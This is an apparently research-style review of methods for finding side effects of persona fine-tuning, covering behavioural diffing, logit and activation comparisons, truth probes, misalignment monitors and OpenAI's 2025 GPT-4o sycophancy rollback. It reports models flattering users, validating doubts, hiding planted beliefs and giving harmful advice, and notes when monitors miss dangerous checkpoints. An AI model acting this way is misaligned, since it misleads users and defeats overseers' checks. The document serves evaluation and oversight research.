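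The most encouraging result for persona fine-tuning is that the language-model method found factual errors in both fine-tuned models without being told to look for them. No other method found them. The errors need to be confirmed with a proper factual test before a developer relies on the finding, because the judge had no reference answers and was instructed to use only the texts provided, not outside knowledge. It may have marked some answers "unsupported" just because they were short. The fine-tuned Qwen averaged 68 tokens per answer, compared with 496 before training. There was also no control model, so the errors may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from its content.

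Both methods missed the assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model made this assumption, using questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", and then looked for it in the WildChat prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 answers to each from both checkpoints, and fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the checkpoints. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another. The behaviour hardly appeared in the text, so reading the answers more carefully would not have found it, though *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that shifts in logits can reveal changes that outputs don't show.

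The differences between the two Gemini versions were real but mostly cosmetic. A direct count showed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The count is close to the 11.4% frequency in the table, which is some evidence that the judge's frequencies reflect actual rates. The language model wrote that the preview uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters.

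### How many of the findings are real

A search that produces dozens of hypotheses will produce some false ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* that when language models searched for behaviour patterns without statistical safeguards, 40 to 95% of the patterns they reported were false. Adding a safeguard reduced the false share to roughly the 10% target, but the search found 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries. These searches examined single models, so the rates for pairs of checkpoints may differ.

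Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built such a safeguard into diffing. They group the prompts by topic and have a language model write one hypothesis per topic from about 20 pairs of answers. A second model then reads new answers one at a time, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description of either checkpoint. A statistical test on these scores gives each hypothesis a p-value. To limit false discoveries to a share $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest rank that satisfies

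$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

With 40 hypotheses and $q=0.05$, a hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.00125 to pass if no others do. The harmful-advice hypothesis for Qwen would pass easily, because the judge picked the fine-tuned model on all 17 prompts. If the judge had picked it on only 13, the p-value would be about 0.025, which passes only if about half of the 40 hypotheses pass. Detecting rare side effects therefore requires either near-perfect accuracy from the judge or many more test prompts.

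Pope and colleagues also used open-ended comparison to find changes that a fixed test mostly missed. They edited the weights of Llama 3 8B to change ten facts. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its character barely changed. But in free text the edited model drifted into politics related to Albania and the Soviet Union, described entertainers as political figures, and more often justified harm or deception. One edit concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, which probably explains the drift.

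### When the intended style is the largest difference

In persona fine-tuning, the developer wants the model's style to change, so the largest difference between the checkpoints will be one that everybody already knows about. That difference may obscure the ones that matter, which was not a problem with the harmful Qwen model.

How much the intended persona change crowds out side effects depends on how many hypotheses a method keeps. VibeCheck keeps the axes that come up most often. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 features with the largest gaps and wrote at most ten hypotheses. If the persona is warm, hypotheses about sympathy, exclamation marks and friendly openings could take up all ten.

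Pope and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt 36 personas and ran their method four times on each. The method found the persona in every run, which they count as a success. But on average 65% of the topics yielded a hypothesis that described the persona, and most of the remaining hypotheses described related, vaguer traits. Few hypotheses were left that could have described a side effect. However, the experiment didn't look for side effects, and there may have been few to find.

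The Qwen result shows that a large difference doesn't always hide a small one. The fine-tuned model's answers were about a seventh as long as before, yet harmful advice on a few percent of prompts still formed its own cluster. It probably helped that the clustering method has no fixed limit on the number of hypotheses. Harmful advice is also much more noticeable than a correction that has become slightly too gentle, which the model that lists the differences might simply call "warmer".

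A hypothesis about style can also obscure a side effect. Pope and colleagues found that their hypotheses often combine tone, style and content in one long statement. If the search produces "is warmer, more encouraging and less likely to challenge the user", the judge could pick the right checkpoint 95% of the time from the warmth alone, even if the last, worrying part is false. A developer should test each part of such a hypothesis separately.

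After the first round, VibeCheck partly addresses crowding by collecting the pairs on which the known axes fail to identify the model and searching those for new axes. Running three rounds instead of one raised the classifier's accuracy on the Llama comparison from 69% to 80%. With a strong persona, however, the known axes would identify the model almost every time, leaving few pairs to search. In a comparison of mathematics answers, the classifier was already right 97% of the time. That comparison used only problems that both models had solved, so that errors wouldn't distract from style. A developer looking for side effects has to keep differences in style from hiding errors.

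### Ordinary prompts and missed differences

Even without crowding, an open-ended search can miss a side effect that few prompts trigger, just as benchmarks do. Warm models' error rate rose by 11 percentage points on prompts containing a false belief. If 3% of 1,000 ordinary prompts contain one, that rise adds only about three wrong answers, too few to form a cluster, compared with about 110 if every prompt did.

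Kempf and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt, so their search couldn't detect a model that gives in when the user objects. Pope and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

Nobody can count the differences that a search misses in a real pair of checkpoints, because there is no complete list to compare with. Frequency and accuracy describe only the hypotheses that the search produced. Dunlap and colleagues came closest to having such a list when they compared answers from ChatGPT and people. An earlier study had asked 200 annotators to describe how the two differed, and VibeCheck found most of the differences they described. It missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts, which is the kind of difference a persona developer needs to know about. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed it because GPT-4o has the same weakness.

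Repeating the search helps a little, since VibeCheck finds somewhat different axes each time. But runs that use the same reading model tend to miss the same things, so two matching lists of axes don't show that either is complete.

### Choosing prompts for sensitive situations

Changing the prompts is the remedy researchers have tried most. Pope and colleagues used three sets of prompts to compare a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no differences on statements about character and almost none on TruthfulQA. On prompts that ask for facts about people and groups, they found about ten differences per run, including more false statements and more incomplete answers. The effect was mild, but a developer who used only the statements about character would have missed it.

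For a warm persona, the obvious prompts to use are ones where a user is sad, mistaken, asking for medical help or seeking approval for a bad plan. The warmth experiment already has thousands of these. Choosing them reintroduces a guess about where problems will appear, though not about what they will be. Some ordinary prompts should also be included to catch unexpected behavior like the goblins.

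An alternative is to let an agent write the prompts. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model has up to ten turns to question both models, form a hypothesis and try to disprove it. The team ran the agent from 50 starting prompts. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. It found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

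The agent was better at finding a behaviour than at working out when it occurs. In one test, a model changed its Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but didn't connect it to animals. With a model fine-tuned to be warm, it might similarly report more agreement with false claims but miss that this happens mainly when the user is sad.

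Agents can also stop at the most obvious differences. When Google DeepMind tested an agent on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, the agent again missed the assumption. It reported instead that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer mentioned being an AI when giving sensitive advice. These side effects seem real, and the second could matter to users.

Sycophancy may be another case. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested several generations of Gemini models for it and found a small but statistically clear increase in the average score, from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5. When the agent compared the Flash-Lite models of those generations, the three findings Google DeepMind highlights were a trailing line break, a stock heading after code and a change in how the models refuse. One of the agent's other findings may have concerned sycophancy,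 and the increase was concentrated in certain models. Still, the contrast suggests that developers need a targeted test for any side effect they already worry about.

### Matching or removing the style

Another remedy is to compare the persona checkpoint's answers with answers that have the same style but don't come from persona training. These could be warm rewrites of the starting checkpoint's answers, which can also be used to measure a judge's preference for style. When both sets of answers are warm, the remaining differences are more likely to be side effects. A system prompt could instead give the starting checkpoint the persona, but this comparison would miss any side effects that the prompted and trained personas share.

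No published diffing study seems to have used a control with matched style. Cheung and Yang did something similar in a targeted test. Their safer models still wrote more warmly than the starting checkpoints, so a colder tone couldn't explain why they gave fewer harmful answers. The 11 released personas from Open Character Training would allow a related check without new training. A difference from the starting checkpoint that appears in all 11 personas probably comes from further training in general, while one that appears only in the loving persona probably comes from that persona.

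Rewriting both checkpoints' answers to remove their style before comparing them would also work, and it doesn't require training another model. Researchers have tried this when grading answers or identifying who wrote them, but apparently not when comparing models. The results depend heavily on the rewriting instructions. For example, *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used a rewriting prompt to hide whether a person or a model had written a peer review. The prompt removes first-person wording and emphatic adjectives, but it also removes hedges such as "may" and "might", so it would hide a loss of expressed doubt.

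Matching the style can also have unexpected effects on a judge. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), judge models paraphrased a competitor's answers to sound like their own. This was meant to reduce their bias towards their own answers, but it increased it, apparently because they then favoured the opinion they agreed with. In diffing, it helps if the judge pays more attention to content than style. But a judge that checks which answer contains false information might mistake an opinion it disagrees with for an error, so hypotheses about facts need reference answers.

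A rewrite for persona diffing should therefore drop greetings, sympathy and jokes but keep every claim, hedge, refusal and piece of advice. Smaller changes in content would then be more likely to form their own cluster. The original answers are also worth searching, since some side effects are in the wording itself.

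## Comparing token probabilities and internal activations

A developer who has both checkpoints can compare how they process text before either has written an answer. Some methods need only the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. Others need the internal activations, which people outside the company usually can't see. Both kinds can detect changes too small or too rare to show in a few thousand answers. But most reveal what the training data was about, and the developer already knows it was warm. It is harder to learn whether the model has also become less truthful.

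### Words that training made more likely

*Diff Mining* runs both checkpoints on the same ordinary web text. For a context $x$ and a possible next token $v$, it computes the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

At each position $t$ of each text $n$, it lists the $K$ tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how many of these lists, written $S^{(n,t)}$, contain each token:

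$$s(v)=\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

The default settings take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts and list 100 tokens at each position, which gives 30,000 lists. Counting across this many positions reveals small but consistent changes. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. That multiplies the odds of "cake" by about 19 relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. In a text about something else, "cake" would still be far too unlikely for the model to write.

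The method also works with log-probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant at each position and so give the same ranking. Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities, but often for only a few tokens.

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that they favour recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, yet one pass over web text turned up words related to at least a third of them. The lowercase word "chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the resulting word lists. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" appeared in nearly 8%, so someone still has to pick out the meaningful ones. Multilingual text also turned up colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that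 had not shown up with the English text.

*Diff Mining* is one of the few methods in this group that researchers have tried on a persona-tuned model. For the mathematics-loving persona from Open Character Training, words for "mathematics" in several languages led the ranking and appeared in up to 85% of the lists. These results clearly reveal the persona, but it is also obvious to anyone who chats with the model. Nearly all of the 100 top tokens were mathematical, which left few places for tokens that might point to side effects. One exception was the end-of-text token, which appeared in 69% of the lists. Training may have made the model stop sooner, or the token may only reflect the length of the training examples.

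A second way of combining the differences could reduce this crowding. It puts the largest increases into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is then a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one of five groups held baking words and another held programming words. The other three held words in capitals, word endings and miscellaneous words with the same capitalisation. With a persona-tuned model, one group might hold tokens related to the persona and another might hold tokens related to a side effect, but *Diff Mining* doesn't report trying this.

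The method has found at least one unintended change. When the training data for the baking facts included general web text, pornographic words often became more likely, perhaps because that text contained them. This side effect was visible because it involves distinctive words, which factual errors generally don't. A model that has become reluctant to correct people might give lower scores to openings such as "Actually" or "No".

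The standard count leaves out tokens whose scores fell during training. Swapping the two checkpoints reverses the sign of every difference, so the same program would list the tokens that training suppressed. The text should include messages from mistaken users, cut off where the assistant's answer begins. It would also be worth looking for words that express doubt. After another Llama model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "Maybe" and "Perhaps" were among its most boosted tokens, so the loss of such words in a more assertive persona might be just as visible.

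### Exaggerating the change

Logit-difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, uses the same differences while the model is writing. In its simplest form, the model chooses each token from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the fine-tuned model, and larger values push it further in the direction in which training moved it.

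Suppose a single token decides whether the model endorses a user's bad plan, and training raised its probability from 0.1% to 1%. Amplification with $\alpha=1$ raises the probability to about 9%, and with $\alpha=2$ to about 51%. A tester would need roughly 300 samples from the trained model without amplification for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, but only 31 with $\alpha=1$. If the probability had been 1% both before and after training, amplification wouldn't change it, as long as the other tokens' scores hadn't moved.

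The amplified rate isn't the rate users would see, so the method finds candidates to test on the ordinary model. *Diff Mining* points out that a token that training boosted but left very improbable may need an $\alpha$ so large to appear that the text becomes incoherent.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on the technique, but there seems to be no published trial on a deliberately persona-tuned model. Amplification exaggerates the persona as well as any side effects, so a warm model would start to gush, and a reader couldn't easily tell a side effect from exaggerated warmth. As in behavioural diffing, the "before" scores could come from the starting checkpoint prompted to be warm.

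### Measuring a trait inside the model

With access to activations, a developer can look for a named trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. Starting from a description of a trait in words, a language model writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers:

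$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

To measure a checkpoint's shift, the tester runs both checkpoints on the same prompts and projects the change in their average activations onto the vector:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activations while it generates text causes the model to flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector causes it to invent facts. This is evidence that the vectors affect behaviour rather than only correlate with it.

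Across models fine-tuned on many datasets, shifts along the vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and "evil" correlated strongly with how much of each trait the models showed. The correlation also held for traits that the training data wasn't about. For example, training on wrong answers to mathematics problems made a model more sycophantic, more likely to hallucinate and more malicious.

This is the most direct evidence that activations can reveal the kinds of damage persona fine-tuning might cause. But the researchers built many of the datasets to induce these traits, which widened the range of outcomes and made a high correlation easier to get. The vectors might not register a smaller change, such as a rise of a few points in factual errors. In addition, "hallucination" here means inventing information, which is different from a warm model softening a true correction until it misleads.

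The vectors can also help predict trait changes before training starts. The researchers projected each training answer and the model's own answer to the same prompt onto a vector, and the difference between the two projections predicted how strongly the trained model would show the trait. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, training on the examples with the highest sycophancy readings produced the most sycophantic models. A developer could run this check on warm rewrites like those of Ibrahim and colleagues before training on them.

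Persona fine-tuning creates a problem for these readings because trait directions overlap. Suppose that the vectors for warmth and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.4, and that training moves the activations 5 units along the warmth vector and nowhere else. The sycophancy reading then rises by $0.4\times5=2$ units, even if the model flatters nobody. Writing $s$ and $w$ for the two vectors, scaled to length 1, a developer can remove the shared part:

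$$s'=s-(s\cdot w)\,w$$

Movement along the warmth vector doesn't affect a reading along $s'$. But if warmth makes the model more sycophantic, the subtraction could remove the side effect along with the false positive, so it's safer to report readings with and without the subtraction and check both against a behavioural test.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used seven persona vectors to compare models fine-tuned to give advice with their starting checkpoint. It ran both the original and fine-tuned models' answers through the starting checkpoint, then divided the average shift along each vector by the standard deviation among the original answers. The version fine-tuned on human answers shifted by 2.4 standard deviations toward "impolite", 2.1 toward "apathetic", 1.6 toward "humorous" and 1.5 toward "evil". If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 2.4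 puts the average new answer above about 99% of the original ones. Versions trained with reference-guided answers or online reinforcement learning stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original on all seven traits.

The readings can distinguish training methods that greatly change a model's manner from those that barely change it. Their names should be interpreted cautiously, though, and the paper warns against treating the readings as independent psychological assessments. Some of the shift toward "evil" might be bluntness, since the same answers also moved far toward "impolite".

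The result also depends on which checkpoint processes the answers. Another direction in the study, the "Assistant Axis", measures how closely a model resembles its default assistant character. One fine-tuned version's score fell by 0.06 standard deviations when the starting checkpoint processed its answers, and by 0.63 when the fine-tuned checkpoint processed them. The text had hardly changed on this measure, but the network's processing of it had. A developer comparing two reports of "persona drift" therefore needs to know whether each one measured a change in the text or in the processing.

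### Seven traits as a warning system

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined several directions into an alarm meant to catch emergent misalignment during training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

They built directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each came from five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, each paired with 30 questions. At every tenth training step, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded its activations just before it would start to answer. The movement along each direction since the start of training is

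$$\Delta s_t^{(k)}=\left(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$ and $\bar h^{(k)}$ the average activation at checkpoint $k$. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%.

The team calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Based on GPT-4o's grading of their answers, 217 of the 468 test checkpoints were dangerous. The table compares the monitor with simpler ones.

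| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector ("evil") | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. It used one direction, compared with seven for the other method, so this result doesn't show that a set of several persona vectors would do as badly.

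A monitor built on seven style directions (verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity) did much worse. It missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, not much better than the 43.9% missed with random directions. Measuring how warm or funny a model has become is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has become harmful. The study trained no model toward warmth or humour, so it doesn't show what the alignment directions would register after persona fine-tuning.

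A matched experiment shows why the size of an activation shift is weak evidence of harm. The team fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless training moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did. Yet no more than 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor still distinguished dangerous checkpoints from safe ones fairly well, missing 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagging 0.9% of the safe ones, because it used the pattern across the seven traits. Kaplan used the same team's code to take the activation readings that shifted while a reasoning model's answers hardly changed.

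The pattern doesn't show which trait got worse. Nghiem and colleagues advise against reading the seven numbers as separate measures of behaviour, partly because the directions overlap, with cosines as large as 0.66 in absolute value. A fall in the "honesty" number could come from a change in helpfulness, and a rise in "confidence" isn't evidence about calibration unless someone also measures accuracy.

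The alarm usually doesn't come early either. In 24 dangerous training runs, it went off before the answers crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its advantage is that 115 short readings take much less work than generating and grading hundreds of answers at every checkpoint.

Small changes in the set-up made the random forest monitor unreliable. Paraphrasing the system prompts used to derive the directions raised the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed from 1.8% to 8.8%, and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA raised it to about 22%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that it hadn't been calibrated for, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16.4%. When the researchers removed almost all the strongly harmful examples from the calibration data, it missed 68%.

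A version for persona fine-tuning would therefore need examples of persona training that reduced truthfulness and some that didn't. Nghiem and colleagues used 156 labelled checkpoints for each model. To match that, a developer would have to run a factual test on well over a hundred persona checkpoints, which makes sense only for a company that trains many personas on the same base model.

### Reading the subject of the training data

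The trait methods need somebody to name the traits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, start from the change itself. Their activation difference lens runs both checkpoints on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

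The researchers translate the average into words in two ways. They insert it into a short prompt and record which tokens the model then predicts, or they add it to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote about high-growth stocks.

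They tested the method on 33 models with planted changes, such as false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a fondness for cats. A GPT-5 agent that received the method's results and could send five prompts to both checkpoints identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

An agent can identify the aim of fine-tuning more easily than it can recognise harm from it. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent's answer counted as a success if it identified the data as medical. Six of the 33 models had learned from harmful advice, and the agent reliably recognised bad data or odd behaviour in three of them when it used the activation results alone. For persona fine-tuning, an equivalent success would be finding that the model was trained on warm conversations, which the developer already knows.

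Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding one part web text to ten parts training text weakened them considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale, where 2 means getting the general topic right. In a similar comparison on one family of baking models, *Diff Mining* found more relevant words than the activation difference lens at every ratio, up to twice as much unrelated text as training text.

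The models often learned the planted beliefs despite the mixing. Mixing made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it had a much smaller effect on the other two models. A developer who adds ordinary conversations to the persona data to protect the model's other skills might therefore hide the traces without preventing the side effects, so finding no traces would be weak evidence that there are no side effects.

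The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a subject, the model lowers its loss by always slightly favoring that subject. In support of this, removing the average activation difference made the models worse on their training data and made two of the three better at predicting other text. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

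Persona fine-tuning falls in between, because Ibrahim and colleagues' conversations cover many subjects but every answer has the same tone. If the overfitting account is right, the average difference should mostly encode that tone. A rise in errors about medical facts would be hard to see in the average difference, because such errors have no common theme.

### Learning which features are new

A crosscoder splits the change into many parts instead of averaging it. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both checkpoints share one list of features $z$, but each has its own decoder, which turns the features back into activations. If $d_i$ is the part of a decoder that belongs to feature $i$, the ratio

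$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{before}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{after}}\rVert}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both checkpoints use equally. It is near 1 for one that only the earlier checkpoint uses, and near 0 for one that only the later checkpoint uses.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Training rewards them for reconstructing activations accurately, and a feature that is rare or weak contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a penalty for failing to predict them:

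$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\bigl\lVert (b-a)-(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})\,z_{\text{new}}\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, $D$ is a decoder, and $z_{\text{new}}$ contains only the reserved features. This version found a feature connected with the change in all ten models with planted changes, while the best older version did so in six.

In the models trained on harmful advice, the method found two features that affected the answers. Strengthening one made the answers more harmful, even in the model from before fine-tuning, so training seems to have activated something that was already there. The other feature concerned refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful requests. The researchers had not set up the method to look for refusal, so this is the best example in the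 group of an internal comparison revealing a possible side effect. But the experiment only shows what happens when researchers adjust the feature by hand, not how much refusal rates changed in ordinary use.

A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The ratios for the reserved features ranged only from 0.492 to 0.506, and none of those features had a consistent effect on the answers. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies have identical activations on any text. A persona developer would learn more from comparing two control models trained on different samples of neutral conversations, because those models would differ in many small ways that have nothing to do with a persona.

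Delta-Crosscoder also takes more work than the other methods. The researchers trained it on about 200 million tokens, including the two checkpoints' answers to 200,000 prompts. They tested it only on planted facts, secret words, hidden preferences and harmful advice. A persona would probably produce strong new features for its tone, and it is unknown whether weaker features for sycophancy or lost hedging would stand out next to them.

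### Does a truth probe survive fine-tuning?

A truth probe looks like the obvious instrument for finding a loss of truthfulness. It is usually a linear classifier that reads the activations $h$ for a statement and estimates whether the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

A developer could train the probe on the starting checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the persona checkpoint. Suppose the warm model's answer states that coughing can relieve a heart attack. If the probe classifies this claim as false, the model probably still represents the fact, even though its answer contradicts it. If the probe classifies the claim as true, either the model's representation of the fact has changed or the probe no longer works. Distinguishing these cases would help with the dispute over the warmth experiments, because a model that still represents a fact but softens it to suit the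 user has a different fault from one that has lost the fact.

Published results only partly show whether a probe still works after this move. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), the study closest in design, scores a base model's attention heads for truthfulness and applies the scores to models fine-tuned from it, such as the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Attention heads are the parts of a network that pass information between tokens. The premise is that fine-tuned models inherit the heads that matter for truthfulness. Even if they do, a developer would have to show that a reading from those heads falls when a model's answers become less truthful.

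*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after five models were fine-tuned on wrong answers, probes separated honest from dishonest conditions better than before. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.725 to 0.838 before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added 0.162 to 0.275. The increase isn't evidence that fine-tuning did no harm, because a probe could in principle get better at spotting dishonesty precisely because training had made the model more dishonest. The new probes may also have detected a signature of the fine-tuning itself, which the paper doesn't rule out. Because the probes were trained separately before and after fine-tuning, comparing them doesn't show that an old probe would still work.

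*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more worrying result for persona work. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies did not work well on those five. The directions for sycophantic lies and for the other kinds of truth were more closely aligned in base models than in chat models, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to move sycophantic falsehood onto a separate direction. If persona fine-tuning moves it further, a probe trained on plain facts could miss the falsehoods that a warm model tells to please people. Probes trained on all the domains together did well on each, which suggests including sycophantic examples in the training data from the start.

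Probes also have a more general weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the claims that such methods can support and puts a successful probe near the bottom. Such a probe shows that the activations contain some information about truth, but to show that the model uses this information when it answers, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answers change.

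A confidence probe could be trained to predict from the starting checkpoint's activations whether its answer is right. Developers could then apply the probe to the fine-tuned model to see whether a persona changed the internal signal, the percentage confidence the model states, or only its choice of words. No published test appears to have applied such a probe before and after fine-tuning, whether for a persona or for another purpose.

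A first trial could use the "loving" personas that Maiya and colleagues released. TruthfulQA scores fell in the Qwen version but barely changed in the Llama one, so the trial would include one model with a suspected loss and one without. The tester would train a probe on each starting checkpoint and test it on the loving one, using a fixed set of true and false statements that neither model wrote. If the probe fails on the loving checkpoint but a newly trained one succeeds, the information has moved to another direction and the old probe's readings can't be trusted. If the old probe still works, the tester can apply it to the wrong answers that each model gives to mistaken users, and have people check whether those answers are wrong.

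## What happened when persona changes reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update a few days later because it had made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and explains how the update passed the company's review.

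OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. This one wasn't strictly persona fine-tuning, because it also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. It's still the best-documented case of a developer changing a model's manner, checking the change before release and missing a serious side effect.

### How the update passed review

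OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

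A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward prefers an honest answer by 1 point, and user ratings prefer a flattering one by 2 points. If signals that favour flattery make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the net advantage of flattery is

$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to $w$ would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

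Before release, the combined model went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert hands-on testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No warning reported |
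| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and users' approval, and decided to launch.

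The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had exposed the problem, which the review had missed. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Expert testers and user trials

The user trial was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

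The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They are experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. That change seems to have distracted them from its side effect, as can also happen in behavioural diffing.

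The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers' vibe checks. That's hard to dispute in hindsight, but testers may also have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't report how often their doubts prove right. Vague doubts would be more useful if testers saved the answers that troubled them, so that colleagues could build a targeted test from them before the launch decision.

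Formal human comparisons of models take a lot of labour. After users complained that GPT-5 was stiffer than GPT-4o, the data company Surge AI ran a double-blind evaluation in which 490 paid evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

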